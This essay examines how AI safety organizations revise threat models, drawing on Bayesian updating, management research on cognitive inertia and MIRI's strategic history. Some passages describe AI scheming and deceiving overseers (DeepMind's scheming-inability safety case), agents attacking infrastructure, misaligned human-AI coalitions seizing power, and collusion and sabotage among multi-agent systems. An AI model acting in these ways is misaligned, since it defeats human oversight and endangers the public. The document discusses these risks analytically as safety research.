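# How AI safety organizations keep or revise their threat models as AI changes

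## Threat models and how to tell when one is out of date

AI safety organizations work to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. They include charities, teams inside AI companies, and groups that test models, make grants or advise governments. They have to choose what to work on before the harm they fear has happened, so they rely on a threat model, which is an account of how AI could cause serious harm. It covers the kind of system, the route to harm, the timing, and whatever would stop it. The history *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* dates the start of formal work on AI's existential risks to the 2000s. No system of that decade could write an essay or a working program on request, so researchers described machines that nobody had built. Some of those descriptions still guide the field, and people in it disagree about whether they should.

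*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), the safety plan of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, gives a reason for starting so early. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that matches skilled people at most mental work.) When a harm is severe enough, researchers must prepare for it before they have clear evidence that the dangerous ability exists, a problem the plan calls an "evidence dilemma". Some of this early preparation rests on guesses, so somebody has to notice when a guess turns out to be wrong.

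### The parts of a threat model

The term "threat model" comes from computer security, where a defender writes down who might attack and with what means. Meta's safety framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, uses the term in a similar way, to cover how "different threat actors could leverage frontier AI" to bring about a catastrophe. This focus on attackers is too narrow for AI in general. Shah and colleagues also include misalignment, where the AI system itself knowingly acts against its developer's intent, mistakes, and "structural" harms, which arise among many people and systems with no single culprit.

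A threat model might describe an attack on a power grid. The system is an AI model that can find and exploit flaws in industrial software as well as a skilled intruder can. The route is a criminal group that opens an ordinary paid account and uses the model to attack the grid's control software. The timing is two years from now, when forecasters expect models to reach that level. The safeguard is the company that sells access, which watches for suspicious use, limits the ability to customers it has vetted, and protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. If someone releases an equally able model for anyone to download, the system and the route stay the same, but the company's safeguard no longer stops anyone, and the remaining defense is to repair the grid's software faster than attackers can break it. If the ability instead arrives in six months,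 the safeguard may be the right one but not be ready in time.

An AI agent could also attack the same grid unprompted. Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research at OpenAI, argued that the difference between such an attack and human misuse matters less as AI turns from a tool into an agent. Once a person has told an agent to do something harmful, events look much the same as if the agent had started by itself. Ngo proposed thinking about "misaligned coalitions" instead, meaning groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately, and argued that defenders mostly don't need to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge. Scale and setting still matter, since a misaligned model on a lone server in the Bahamas is a very different threat from one deployed throughout a major military.

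A laboratory with the wrong threat model can do excellent safety work that doesn't apply to the AI people actually build. The clearest illustration is *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, an undated set of slides by Rohin Shah, the lead author of the DeepMind plan. Shah splits a threat model into a development model (how people come to build powerful AI) and a risk model (how that AI leads to catastrophe). Many older arguments imagined a machine that maximizes a fixed numerical goal and seeks power and resources to do so. They had a risk model but no development model, because they didn't explain how anyone would end up building such a machine. Accounts that started from language models, or from AI that learns by trial and error, had a development model but didn't explain how the AI would lead to catastrophe. The remedies also depend on the threat model. Against a maximizer,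 one might limit how hard it optimizes or have it learn its goal from human behaviour. Shah's own worry was a neural network that stays competent when the world changes but stops doing what people want. Remedies for that include searching for such failures during training and checking which concepts the network has learned.

The most important claims in a threat model are its core assumptions, those whose failure would invalidate the conclusion. DeepMind, for example, has argued that certain models are safe because they are unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims while deceiving their overseers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) traces that argument to a theory that severe harm requires both situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances) and stealth. The outside reviewers drew up their own list of routes to harm and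 compared it with DeepMind's. Their list includes cases where human error leaves a model with unsafe freedom to act. If any route to severe harm requires no stealth, a model's lack of stealth is not enough to show that it is safe. The reviewers could check the theory because DeepMind had written down its reasoning, as it also did with the background assumptions of its wider safety plan.

### Who holds threat models

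Research nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, have no product to sell and no advanced models of their own, unlike the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Evaluators measure what models can do, and their tests become outdated. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most tasks in its original test took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build harder ones. Funders decide which of these groups can hire. Governments run institutes and convene experts. Singapore convened experts in May 2026 for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which revised a year-old list because AI agents had become more capable and misuse had grown. People within each of these organizations can disagree. In 2022, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team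 went through a well-known list of arguments for AI catastrophe. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* tabulates their anonymous agreement and disagreement with each argument, and notes that they did not speak for the company.

### What changed in AI

In 2016 the most impressive AI systems played games. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol that March, and in 2017 its successor AlphaZero learned chess and Go purely by playing against itself. These programs had one explicit goal, pursued it with superhuman skill, and had no information about the world beyond the board. They fit the picture of a goal-maximizing machine fairly well.

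Language models fitted the earlier threat model badly. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. Both learned a great deal about people by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of human text, and neither had an obvious goal. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, after training them further on human ratings of their answers to do what users asked.

Companies then gave language models tools and let them work on their own, as agents. The usual measure for agents is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. It measures how hard the task is, not how long the AI runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the tasks are mostly tidy software problems with clear success criteria, unlike most jobs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa,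 West and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, according to figures in a later review of that paper. OpenAI's o3 reached about 110 minutes in 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. By May, METR was warning that its test could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

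Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used a harder set of tasks in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models could by then finish work that takes a person about a week and that this time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, though the models still did worse than people on tasks that called for judgment and had no checkable answer.

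Agents also began to work in teams. In September 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents had written in 11 days under one researcher's direction. Two months later a team of 1,000 agents reproduced it in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering, though they started with an outline and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). It is much less clear how large groups of agents behave in less orderly settings. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes collusion and sabotage among the company's agents, and notes that they cooperate well when they can treat one another as tools but struggle when they have to deal with one another as peers.

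### A test for an outdated belief

With that much change in ten years, it is tempting to treat any threat model from 2010 or 2016 as obsolete. Age is a poor guide, though. A threat model has ossified only if it failed to move under evidence that should have moved it, and whether evidence should move a belief depends on two probabilities: how likely the observation was if the threat model is true, and how likely it was if the threat model is false. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule then says how far to go:

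new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an organization gives its threat model a probability of 0.6, or odds of 1.5. A new AI model comes out and is helpful and well behaved. If that had a probability of 0.7 under the threat model and 0.9 otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 0.78. The odds drop to 1.17 and the probability to 0.54, so the organization should change its mind only slightly. But if good behaviour had a probability of only 0.1 under the threat model and still 0.9 otherwise, the ratio is 0.11, the odds drop to 0.17, and the probability falls to 0.14. An organization that barely changes its mind is right in the first case and badly wrong in the second, and someone who sees only how little it changed its mind can't tell which case it is in.

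Small updates also add up. Nine independent observations of the weak kind, each with a ratio of 0.78, would lower a probability of 0.6 to just under 0.14, about as far as the single strong one would. An organization could correctly judge each observation to be minor, leave its estimate unchanged each time, and end up with an estimate that is far too high. Management scholars study the corporate version of this problem under the names cognitive inertia and strategic drift. The calculation assumes the observations are independent, but nine well-behaved chatbots that companies trained in much the same way are closer to one observation than to nine.

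The starting point also matters. Someone who gave the threat model a probability of 0.95 before seeing the strong evidence should end near 0.68, still thinking it more likely true than not. Open-mindedness should therefore be judged by how much a person's estimate changed, since a high remaining level of worry doesn't prove a closed mind.

### Why the numbers are hard to get

The arithmetic is easy once someone supplies the two probabilities, but hardly anyone writes them down before the evidence arrives. One exception is a bet between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected AI progress to be more gradual. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Christiano gave an 8% chance to an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave 16%. Because Yudkowsky's probability was twice Christiano's, Yudkowsky would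 earn one "bit of epistemic credit" if it happened; if it did not, Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit. Christiano also listed the conclusions he would draw, including raising his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which doubles the odds.

AI systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold standard in July 2025, and Christiano later confirmed that Yudkowsky had won their bet. The outcome was unusually clear, but it settled little. Christiano had cautioned at the outset that the result would not bear much on deep facts about intelligence, and the two had looked for a sharper disagreement to bet on but found none. By the time the result came in, one reader of the thread had lost track of which underlying views the bet was supposed to distinguish.

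When even that much isn't written down beforehand, each side estimates the probabilities afterwards. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 should have made MIRI's researchers more hopeful. GPT-4 usually did what people meant and gave sensible answers to moral questions, while MIRI had long presented human values as hard to specify. In effect, Barnett judged such a system rather unlikely under MIRI's old view. Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected advanced AI to have trouble predicting human judgments and that the hard part was getting it to care about them. On that reading, GPT-4 was about as likely whether or not MIRI's view was right, so it justified almost no update. Nobody had asked Yudkowsky the question beforehand, so both were reconstructing what he would have said.

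Two checks help a little. One is to look for dated statements from before the evidence. Barnett did this with MIRI talks from 2016 and 2017, though the two sides then disagreed about what the talks meant. The other is to ask how the opposite observation would have changed confidence in the old view. If good behaviour should lower that confidence from 0.6 to 0.14, then bad behaviour should have raised it to 0.93. Anyone who would have counted a clumsy, amoral GPT-4 as strong support for the old view cannot also treat the real GPT-4 as irrelevant.

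People are best at telling when the timing in a threat model is out of date, because timing forecasts are numerical. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that METR's time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of roughly 15 to 40 hours. Seven weeks later, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, and Cotra publicly called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Corrections can also go the other way. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that very fast progress might have meant an 8-hour horizon by that August, saw no such progress, and concluded that AI was improving only somewhat faster than before. Nobody has a comparable measure for the route to harm, which is the subject of most of the bitter arguments.

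### Threat model, research agenda and public message

An organization can also change its research agenda (the problems it works on because of its threat model) or its public message (what it tells outsiders) without changing the threat model itself. For example, a group might give up a line of research and take up political campaigning because the danger now looks too close for the research to finish in time, while its account of the danger stays the same. A threat model can also change while the research agenda stays the same. Ngo pointed out that much the same monitoring guards against malicious users and misaligned AI, so a team could change its mind about which of them to fear and keep building the same monitor.

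An organization's public messages are even more loosely tied to its threat model. A company that talks less about extinction may now think it less likely, or may have noticed that legislators stop listening when they hear the word. Both explanations make the change in tone fairly probable, so the change is little evidence for either over the other. A cancelled project is somewhat better evidence, because the organization gives something up by cancelling it, but a cancellation caused by a shortage of money or the departure of one senior researcher would look the same from outside. The best evidence is a written account of the organization's reasoning from before the change and another from after it.

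## What management research found about outdated mental models

Management researchers have spent decades studying companies that kept to old beliefs after their market changed. Their work starts with mental models, the simplified pictures of the world that decision-makers reason from. Managers need these models because they receive more information than they could weigh afresh each time. But they also tend to notice facts that fit their model, and they may keep relying on it after the conditions it describes have changed, which researchers call cognitive inertia. A threat model is a mental model too, so these findings bear on AI safety organizations, though the studies are few and most are small. One of the best used an organization's written reasoning from before and after a change, a kind of evidence that is scarce for AI.

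### Two railroads

*Cognitive Change, Strategic Action, and Organizational Renewal* (Barr, Stimpert and Huff, 1992) compared two railroads in the American Midwest, the Chicago and North Western and the Rock Island, from 1949 to 1973. They were about the same size, served the same region and carried similar freight, and both were losing traffic to trucks and barges. Over those 25 years, railroads' share of the American transport market fell from 58.4% to 38.4%. The Rock Island went bankrupt in the mid-1970s, while the North Western was still running when the study appeared.

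The evidence was each railroad's annual letters to shareholders, 50 in all. Two coders identified every causal claim in the letters, such as that bad weather had reduced ore traffic by delaying shipping on the Great Lakes, and mapped the claims as concepts joined by arrows. They agreed about 93% of the time. A change of mind appears on these maps as a new concept, a missing one, or an arrow that has switched from "helps" to "hurts". Barr and colleagues concede that public relations staff may have drafted some letters and that executives leave out what embarrasses them. One advantage of the letters is that they were written without hindsight.

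Barr and colleagues found that the failing railroad, the Rock Island, had noticed the change in its market, contrary to their expectations. In 1950 its managers already made eight points about competition from trucks, airlines, barges and pipelines. But they traced seven of these to government regulation, which left nothing for the railroad itself to fix. From 1954 they called the loss of traffic temporary, and between 1957 and 1961 they didn't mention the competition at all.

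The North Western's managers started with much the same excuses. In 1951 half the concepts in their letter concerned the weather, the government and the economy. Over the next few years they dropped the weather and began comparing themselves unfavourably with other railroads. By 1956, 21 of the 30 concepts were about management, productivity and costs. By 1958 they had reversed their basic belief that higher freight rates would bring in more revenue, and they wanted lower rates to win traffic back from trucks and barges. They cut costs and repaired track, while the Rock Island put off repairs and lobbied for new laws. The Rock Island's managers changed their account only in 1964, when the money was nearly gone, and then fixed on a merger with the Union Pacific railroad. By 1970 everything in their letter concerned either the merger or staying solvent until it happened.

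The financial figures that Barr and colleagues report complicate what looks like a simple story of one company that learned and one that didn't.

| Operating income as a share of revenue | 1949 | 1953 | 1956 | 1960 | 1964 | 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago and North Western | 2.3% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| Rock Island | 16.0% | 19.3% | 12.0% | 4.0% | 3.5% | −5.5% |

In 1956 the North Western's managers had much more reason than the Rock Island's to doubt their old beliefs. A manager whose company earns 12% in a bad year can reasonably call the trouble temporary, but by 1960 that view was much harder to defend. Yet anyone who judged the two strategies by their 1960 results would have preferred the Rock Island's, because the North Western was earning nothing after four years of its new approach.

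In both companies, the big change in beliefs came with a new leader. Ben Heineman, a corporate lawyer who had never been on a railroad's staff, became chairman of the North Western in 1956. Jervis Langdon, who had helped plan the merger of another weak railroad with a stronger one, took over the Rock Island in 1964. A new leader wasn't enough by itself, since the Rock Island changed leaders two other times without changing strategy. The North Western's letters had also been shifting for years before Heineman arrived. Two companies are too few to show whether managers changed their minds or shareholders got different managers.

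Barr and colleagues explain the contrast using a distinction from Chris Argyris, a scholar of organizational learning. In single-loop learning an organization changes its actions but keeps its assumptions, while in double-loop learning it changes the assumptions too. The Rock Island's managers were doing single-loop learning when they tried to raise sales so as to be well placed once the "temporary" slump ended. Giving up the belief that higher rates meant higher revenue was double-loop learning. On the North Western, small adjustments seem to have led up to the large one, although textbooks tend to treat the two kinds of learning as separate levels. Efficiency appeared in the 1953 letter as a minor benefit of diesel locomotives, and five years later it was central to the managers' account of how the railroad could prosper. Barr and colleagues couldn't tell how much new beliefs had prompted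 new actions and how much new actions had prompted new beliefs.

### Estate agents and bankers

Hodgkinson (1997), in *Cognitive Inertia in a Turbulent Market*, surveyed British estate agents at the start of a housing market slump and again 12 to 18 months later. The first survey had 208 respondents from 58 firms, and 114 of them, from 41 firms, answered the second.

The method was a version of the repertory grid, which psychologists use to find out how people tell things apart without asking them to state a theory. Respondents rate a set of items on scales with opposite ends, and a statistical analysis places similar items close together on a map. According to Hodgkinson's doctoral thesis, *Strategic Cognition in a Mature Industry* (1993), each agent rated their own business and 19 kinds of competitor, such as "my major competitor" or an agency owned by a building society, on 21 seven-point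 scales that included profitability, staff training and local knowledge. Two dimensions, an agency's market power and its quality, were enough to summarize the ratings. Agents in different firms and different jobs produced very similar maps.

The first round ran from July to October 1989 and the second from September to December 1990, when the slump was deep. The agents noticed the slump, because their ratings of how lively the market was fell sharply, but their views of the competition hardly changed. Hodgkinson took this as strong support for cognitive inertia, but the evidence is weaker than that, because the agents' beliefs would also have stayed stable if they were still correct. A slump cuts everyone's sales but doesn't necessarily change which agencies are powerful or good. To show inertia, Hodgkinson would have needed a separate measure of how the competition had changed.

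In *Managerial Categorization of Competitors*, Reger and Palmer (1996) studied executives in American financial firms after deregulation had broken down the old boundaries between parts of the industry. The executives still sorted their competitors by those boundaries when they thought carefully, and did so more when they judged automatically. People can evidently know that the world has changed, and explain how, yet still fall back on the old categories when answering quickly.

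A second part of the same work compared three research projects that spanned eight years. As change in the industry sped up, managers' views of the competition grew further apart. Hodgkinson was testing a theory that managers in a mature industry come to share one view, and the estate agents fitted that theory well. The findings on financial executives suggest that upheaval can break such a consensus.

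### How small adjustments add up to drift

Organizations with outdated beliefs often still make many changes. *Managing Strategic Change* (Johnson, 1992) used the term "strategic drift" for a gap between an organization's strategy and its environment that grows through small adjustments. One example is a British menswear chain that did very well in the 1970s by buying cheap clothes in bulk from the Far East for what its managers called "the working lad's market". In the early 1980s, livelier competitors took its customers.

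Managers in this position usually start by applying the existing strategy more strictly, for instance by tightening cost controls. If that fails, they change the strategy but keep their assumptions. The menswear chain decided to become more fashionable, so it copied clothes from boutiques, had them made cheaply in the Far East and sold them at low prices through the same shops. Nobody addressed the shops, the service or the quality of the clothes. Managers reinterpreted market research to fit what they already believed, and outsiders hired to change things didn't last long.

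Meanwhile the gap widens. Managers inside the company have trouble seeing this because familiar measures often do improve results in the short term, and they can point to the changes they are making. Eventually results get bad enough that people stop agreeing on a direction. Johnson calls this period of argument and unease "flux", and it usually hurts performance further. Radical change may follow, often under a leader from outside. If it comes too late, as at the Rock Island, the company fails.

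Johnson's cases come from exercises in which managers described their own companies, so they illustrate the sequence but don't test it. More change isn't always the cure, either. Sammut-Bonnici's encyclopedia entry *strategic drift* warns that some organizations change course too often to give a strategy time to work.

### Polaroid

Polaroid, the maker of instant cameras, is the standard example of a company that mastered a new technology but failed to adapt to it. Tripsas and Gavetti (2000), in *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, traced this failure to two beliefs among its managers. They believed that technical breakthroughs create their own markets, and that a photography company should sell cameras at or below cost and earn its profit on film, as razor makers do on blades.

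Faith in technology gave Polaroid an early start in digital imaging. The company set up a digital imaging group in 1981, and by 1989 it was spending more than 40% of its research budget on the field, according to Davies's *Technology and Strategy*, lecture slides based on the Tripsas and Gavetti study. The group first tried to build a digital camera that printed its own pictures, but neither the sensors nor the printers were good enough, and it then dropped the printer. By 1993 it had a working megapixel camera for consumers, arguably the first anywhere, as Gavetti recounted in the Tuck School of Business' *The Business Case For An Open Mind*.

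Senior managers' belief about film then delayed Polaroid's move into digital cameras. They didn't want to sell a camera that used no film, because the company would have nothing to sell afterwards. Polaroid didn't release a digital camera until 1996, priced at $3,000 to $5,000. By 1997 it had lost $120–130 million on digital imaging, and over 90% of its revenue still came from established products. It went bankrupt in 2001.

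In 1993, though, the managers were right about where their money came from. The Christian Science Monitor's *Polaroid Waits for Research Payoff* (1993) described margins on cameras as low or nil and profits on film as good. The managers were wrong about how long this would last, which is much easier to see now. Retelling has also simplified the order of events. In Gavetti's version, the digital group lost the argument over the camera and had to turn to a digital X-ray machine, which flopped. But Polaroid's medical imaging printer, Helios, which was probably that machine, dates from well before the 1993 prototype. Polaroid announced it in 1989 and was still looking for partners seven years later, as Diagnostic Imaging's *Polaroid's search for Helios partner finds match in Sterling Diagnostic* (1996) reported.

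### Fear as a cause of rigidity

Tripsas and Gavetti wrote mainly about what Polaroid's managers thought, and Hodgkinson and Healey (2011), in *Psychological Foundations of Dynamic Capabilities*, suggested looking at the managers' emotions. On their reading, news about digital photography excited the junior managers and troubled the senior ones, who avoided it because it threatened their beliefs and self-esteem. If so, giving both groups the same information would not have led them to agree. Hodgkinson and Healey were reinterpreting Tripsas and Gavetti's case study, and had no new evidence about what anyone at Polaroid felt.

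Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton described "threat rigidity" in 1981 after reviewing research on individuals, groups and organizations. They argued that people under threat take in less information and fall back on habits they know well, while organizations move decisions up to fewer people at the top. This can work against a familiar danger, because the old habits fit it, but it stops people from learning about a new one.

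The Rock Island's last decade fits this well, since its managers thought about little except the merger as their money ran out. The North Western doesn't fit, because it was the poorer railroad in the early 1950s but the one that experimented. Other theorists predict nearly the opposite, that organizations change only when pressure becomes strong enough to overcome their inertia. Unless researchers can say beforehand which threats will prevent change and which will prompt it, they can explain any outcome afterward.

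Hodgkinson and Healey describe a company whose management team went through a scenario exercise meant to loosen its assumptions. The facilitators had the managers picture threatening futures in vivid detail, which caused so much stress that the managers fell back on ways of avoiding the decision. Hodgkinson and Healey concluded that trying to open people's minds by frightening them can backfire, and that managers need to feel secure enough to question what they believe. This advice is awkward for AI safety organizations, because their work involves imagining disasters. It is plausible, but Hodgkinson and Healey put it forward as a proposition for others to test.

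### Inertia or a reasonable bet?

Researchers wrote up most of these cases because a company failed. Suppose ten companies each face a new technology with a 20% chance of destroying their business, and switching early would cost more than avoiding this risk is worth. All ten sensibly stay as they are, and on average two of them fail. A researcher who interviews the managers of those two will learn that they knew about the technology, argued about it and kept to the old plan, which will look exactly like cognitive inertia. Researchers will probably not write case studies of the eight that made the same choice and prospered.

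Companies can also change a great deal and fail anyway. Gavetti, among many others, has used Kodak as an example alongside Polaroid. Vinokurova (2023), in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, examined half a century of Kodak's internal documents, speeches and financial reports and found little sign of inertia. From the 1980s Kodak had separate business units for digital technology. It invested heavily in research, sold several digital products and bought companies with promising imaging technology. If this is right, Kodak's bankruptcy is weak evidence about whether its managers could revise their beliefs.

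Gavetti and Munir drew quite different lessons from Polaroid's failure. Gavetti concluded that the company's managers should have been more open to what the engineers were offering them. Munir, in a commentary from Cambridge Judge Business School, concluded that the company should have curbed its creativity, because some technical decisions "are too important to leave to engineers".

Companies may also change late for reasons other than outdated beliefs. Barr and Huff (1997) list several that other researchers had proposed, including existing commitments, standard procedures, and spare resources that cushion a company against bad news. For example, a manager may know that the market has changed but be bound by a ten-year contract. *Cognition and Strategic Change* (2003), a commentary on one company's delayed response, questioned for similar reasons whether the managers' thinking was the right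 place to look for an explanation.

*Strategic inertia and renewal* (Perini, Carneiro and Miller, 2024) tries to deal with several causes at once. It compares two multinationals, which it calls Alpha and Beta, that sold consumer goods in Brazil through networks of individual sellers. In the 2010s both faced online shopping and new rivals, and they were short of sellers because a growing economy was giving people steadier jobs. Beta, a Brazilian company whose founders still sat on its board, hired consultants to forecast the industry twenty years ahead and from 2011 branched out into other ways of selling. Alpha, an American company, adapted too little and too late. It was struggling at home, and a failed computer upgrade had severely disrupted its Brazilian orders.

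Perini and colleagues interviewed five current or former senior people from each company and read reports and press coverage from 2009 to 2019. They found that the same cause could push the two companies in opposite directions. Both took pride in past success and later saw their results decline, but the effects of that pride and decline depended on other factors, such as relations between the board and the managers. Beta also had periods of inertia. Comparing a success with a failure is better than studying failures alone, but the interviews took place in 2020 and 2021, after the outcomes were known, and the researchers acknowledge that people misremember and rationalize. With only two companies and many interacting causes, almost any explanation could fit the evidence.

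Overall, the research provides good evidence that managers often notice a change long before they revise their assumptions. It provides much weaker evidence that this delay is usually a mistake, or that companies that revise their beliefs sooner do better.

### What carries over to safety organizations

The finding about noticing is probably the most useful one. People at AI safety organizations follow new models closely and are unlikely to miss a major development. But they could still do what the Rock Island's managers did and explain each development in a way that leaves their existing threat model unchanged. "Today's models behave well only because they are still weak" has the same form as "the loss of traffic is temporary". Either may be true. It helps to ask how long "temporary" is, or how capable a model would have to be before its good behaviour counted as evidence, because an organization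 that can answer has a belief that evidence could change.

The case of Johnson's menswear chain suggests that a safety team may feel no need to reconsider its threat model because it starts new projects every year and publishes steadily, even if all that work rests on the same old assumptions.

The comparison also fails because companies have sales and cost figures to judge themselves by. The North Western's costs stayed high through the 1950s, and Barr and colleagues think this may be why its managers kept trying new ideas. Sammut-Bonnici calls falling performance a late signal that arrives after the damage is done, but a safety organization may not get even that. Its counts of papers, staff and citations can all rise while its account of the danger is wrong.

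The harm these organizations expect has mostly not happened. Railroad managers who expect lost traffic to return have reason to doubt it if the traffic is still gone after ten years. But ten years without an AI catastrophe could mean that the threat model was wrong, that safeguards worked, or that the dangerous systems don't exist yet. Smaller incidents and tests of current AI systems provide some evidence, but people disagree about how much they reveal about more capable ones.

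Safety organizations don't really have customers. A shopper who dislikes a shirt stops buying it, whatever the retailer believes about fashion, but a donor pays for work meant to protect other people and usually can't tell whether it has. If donors share the organization's threat model, they can keep giving whether the model is right or wrong, much as good profits reassured the Rock Island railroad's managers in the early 1950s. A safety team inside an AI company depends on a parent that sells the technology, so it may instead face pressure to adopt beliefs that make the product look safe.

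The consequences of error also differ between companies and AI safety organizations. Barr and colleagues quote a remark that doctors would rather diagnose a healthy person as sick than a sick person as healthy. A company that holds on to an unlikely belief mostly wastes money, so a railroad that saw a 14% chance of its old traffic coming back would have been foolish to wait for it. But a safety organization that sees a 14% chance of catastrophe may be right to continue exactly the same work, as long as it really has lowered its estimate to 14% and tells its donors so.

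## How MIRI changed its plans and kept its central argument

MIRI has explained most of its changes of direction in writing, so an outsider can compare its reasons with its conclusions, much as Barr and colleagues did with the railroads' letters to shareholders. Its central argument has hardly changed since the mid-2000s. MIRI argues that an AI much smarter than people won't share human values just because it is smart, that nobody knows how to give it those values, and that building it anyway would probably lead to human extinction. Its plans for preventing this have changed every few years.

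### The founding belief

Malo Bourgon, who had recently become MIRI's chief executive, recounted its history in a strategy update (MIRI, 2024). Yudkowsky founded the organization with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality, so a sufficiently smart machine would be good without help. When Yudkowsky first looked closely at what it would take to make such a machine safe, he decided that the assumption was completely wrong. Around 2003, MIRI turned to alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend.

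This was a drastic case of double-loop learning, since MIRI went from hastening smarter-than-human AI to fearing it. The change came from an argument rather than an experiment, and no AI system of the time could have prompted it. An argument was enough because the old belief was a claim about all possible minds, which one convincing counterexample could refute. MIRI's later papers used contraception as an example. People understand that evolution "designed" sex for reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway. A machine could likewise fully understand its designers' purpose without adopting it.

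Bourgon wrote this account two decades after the events, and MIRI sometimes describes its history as more consistent than this. In an appeal for donations, MIRI (2025) said its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 was technical research on building such AI without catastrophe, which leaves out the years when it saw no danger.

### Research from 2006 to 2020

Between about 2006 and 2012, MIRI mostly tried to build communities of people who cared about existential risk and wanted to reason better. In 2013 it turned to what it called agent foundations, the attempt to define mathematically what it means for a system to reason, decide and pursue goals. A real AI is part of the world it reasons about. The usual theory instead treats an agent as something outside the world that exchanges signals with it through a fixed channel, so much of the theory's mathematics fails for a real AI. Later examples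 of MIRI's work on this include Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames", in which the boundary between agent and environment depends on how one chooses to divide up a situation, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's "infra-Bayesianism", which deals with reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the truth.

MIRI's history gives no outside evidence for either of these moves. They changed the research agenda and left the threat model alone.

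In 2017 MIRI began a larger project to find a foundation for powerful AI other than gradient descent, one that would produce systems whose reasoning people could understand. Gradient descent, the training method behind nearly all modern AI, adjusts a network's weights a little at a time to reduce its errors, and it produces a system whose workings nobody designed. MIRI kept most of the project secret. In December 2019 it reported "steady progress" along with disappointment at the concrete results. A year later Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced that the project had "largely failed" and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to keep their main efforts there (MIRI 2020).

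MIRI thought the research was moving too slowly to be ready before someone built AGI. GPT-3 came out the same year, but MIRI didn't mention it among its reasons. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others looked for something new. MIRI told its donors all this and held no fundraiser that winter, preferring to wait until it had firmer plans. It could afford to wait because it had already received about $6.4 million from supporters that year and was due to receive a further grant of $563,000.

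Soares said he didn't know whether the project had failed because his team carried it out badly, because the problem was so hard, or because the underlying theory was flawed. The answer matters for the threat model, because the failure would support MIRI's pessimism if the problem was very hard but would not be evidence about AI if the team had carried the project out badly. If the theory was flawed, that would be a reason to trust MIRI's understanding of minds a little less, and some of its pessimism was based on that understanding. MIRI never settled the question in public, and many of its staff, including Soares, kept some hope in the theory.

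MIRI said that losing faith in its own approach had not made it less pessimistic about everyone else's. This position was mostly right, though an unsympathetic reader might see it as stubborn single-loop learning. A small team trying to replace the method behind nearly all modern AI would probably fail whether alignment is close to impossible or merely difficult. If the chance of failure was 95% in the first case and 85% in the second, the likelihood ratio is only 1.12. The failure should therefore hardly change anyone's view of how hard alignment is, and it doesn't show that rival approaches work.

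But the same arithmetic weakens MIRI's case, because MIRI later treated its own lack of progress as part of the evidence that the world's situation was dire. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 update objected to this inference, estimating that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever formed original approaches to alignment and that many of them thought in similar concepts. Nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they all assumed absolute rest, which made the problem look hopeless. The commenter worried that MIRI was too attached to its own concepts and was mistaking their limits for the limits of the subject.

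### The turn to politics

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan and writing down its background views, which were very bleak. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone, and that people could only hope for a miracle that violated some part of his model of the situation. On April Fool's Day 2022, he announced a new strategy for MIRI called "death with dignity", ostensibly as a joke (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

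In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities. Its goal was an international agreement to stop progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. MIRI had previously put more hope in a technical solution, despite seeing little progress toward one, because it thought such an agreement would be so difficult to reach. It changed its mind because it had less hope for the research and people outside the field had started to listen.

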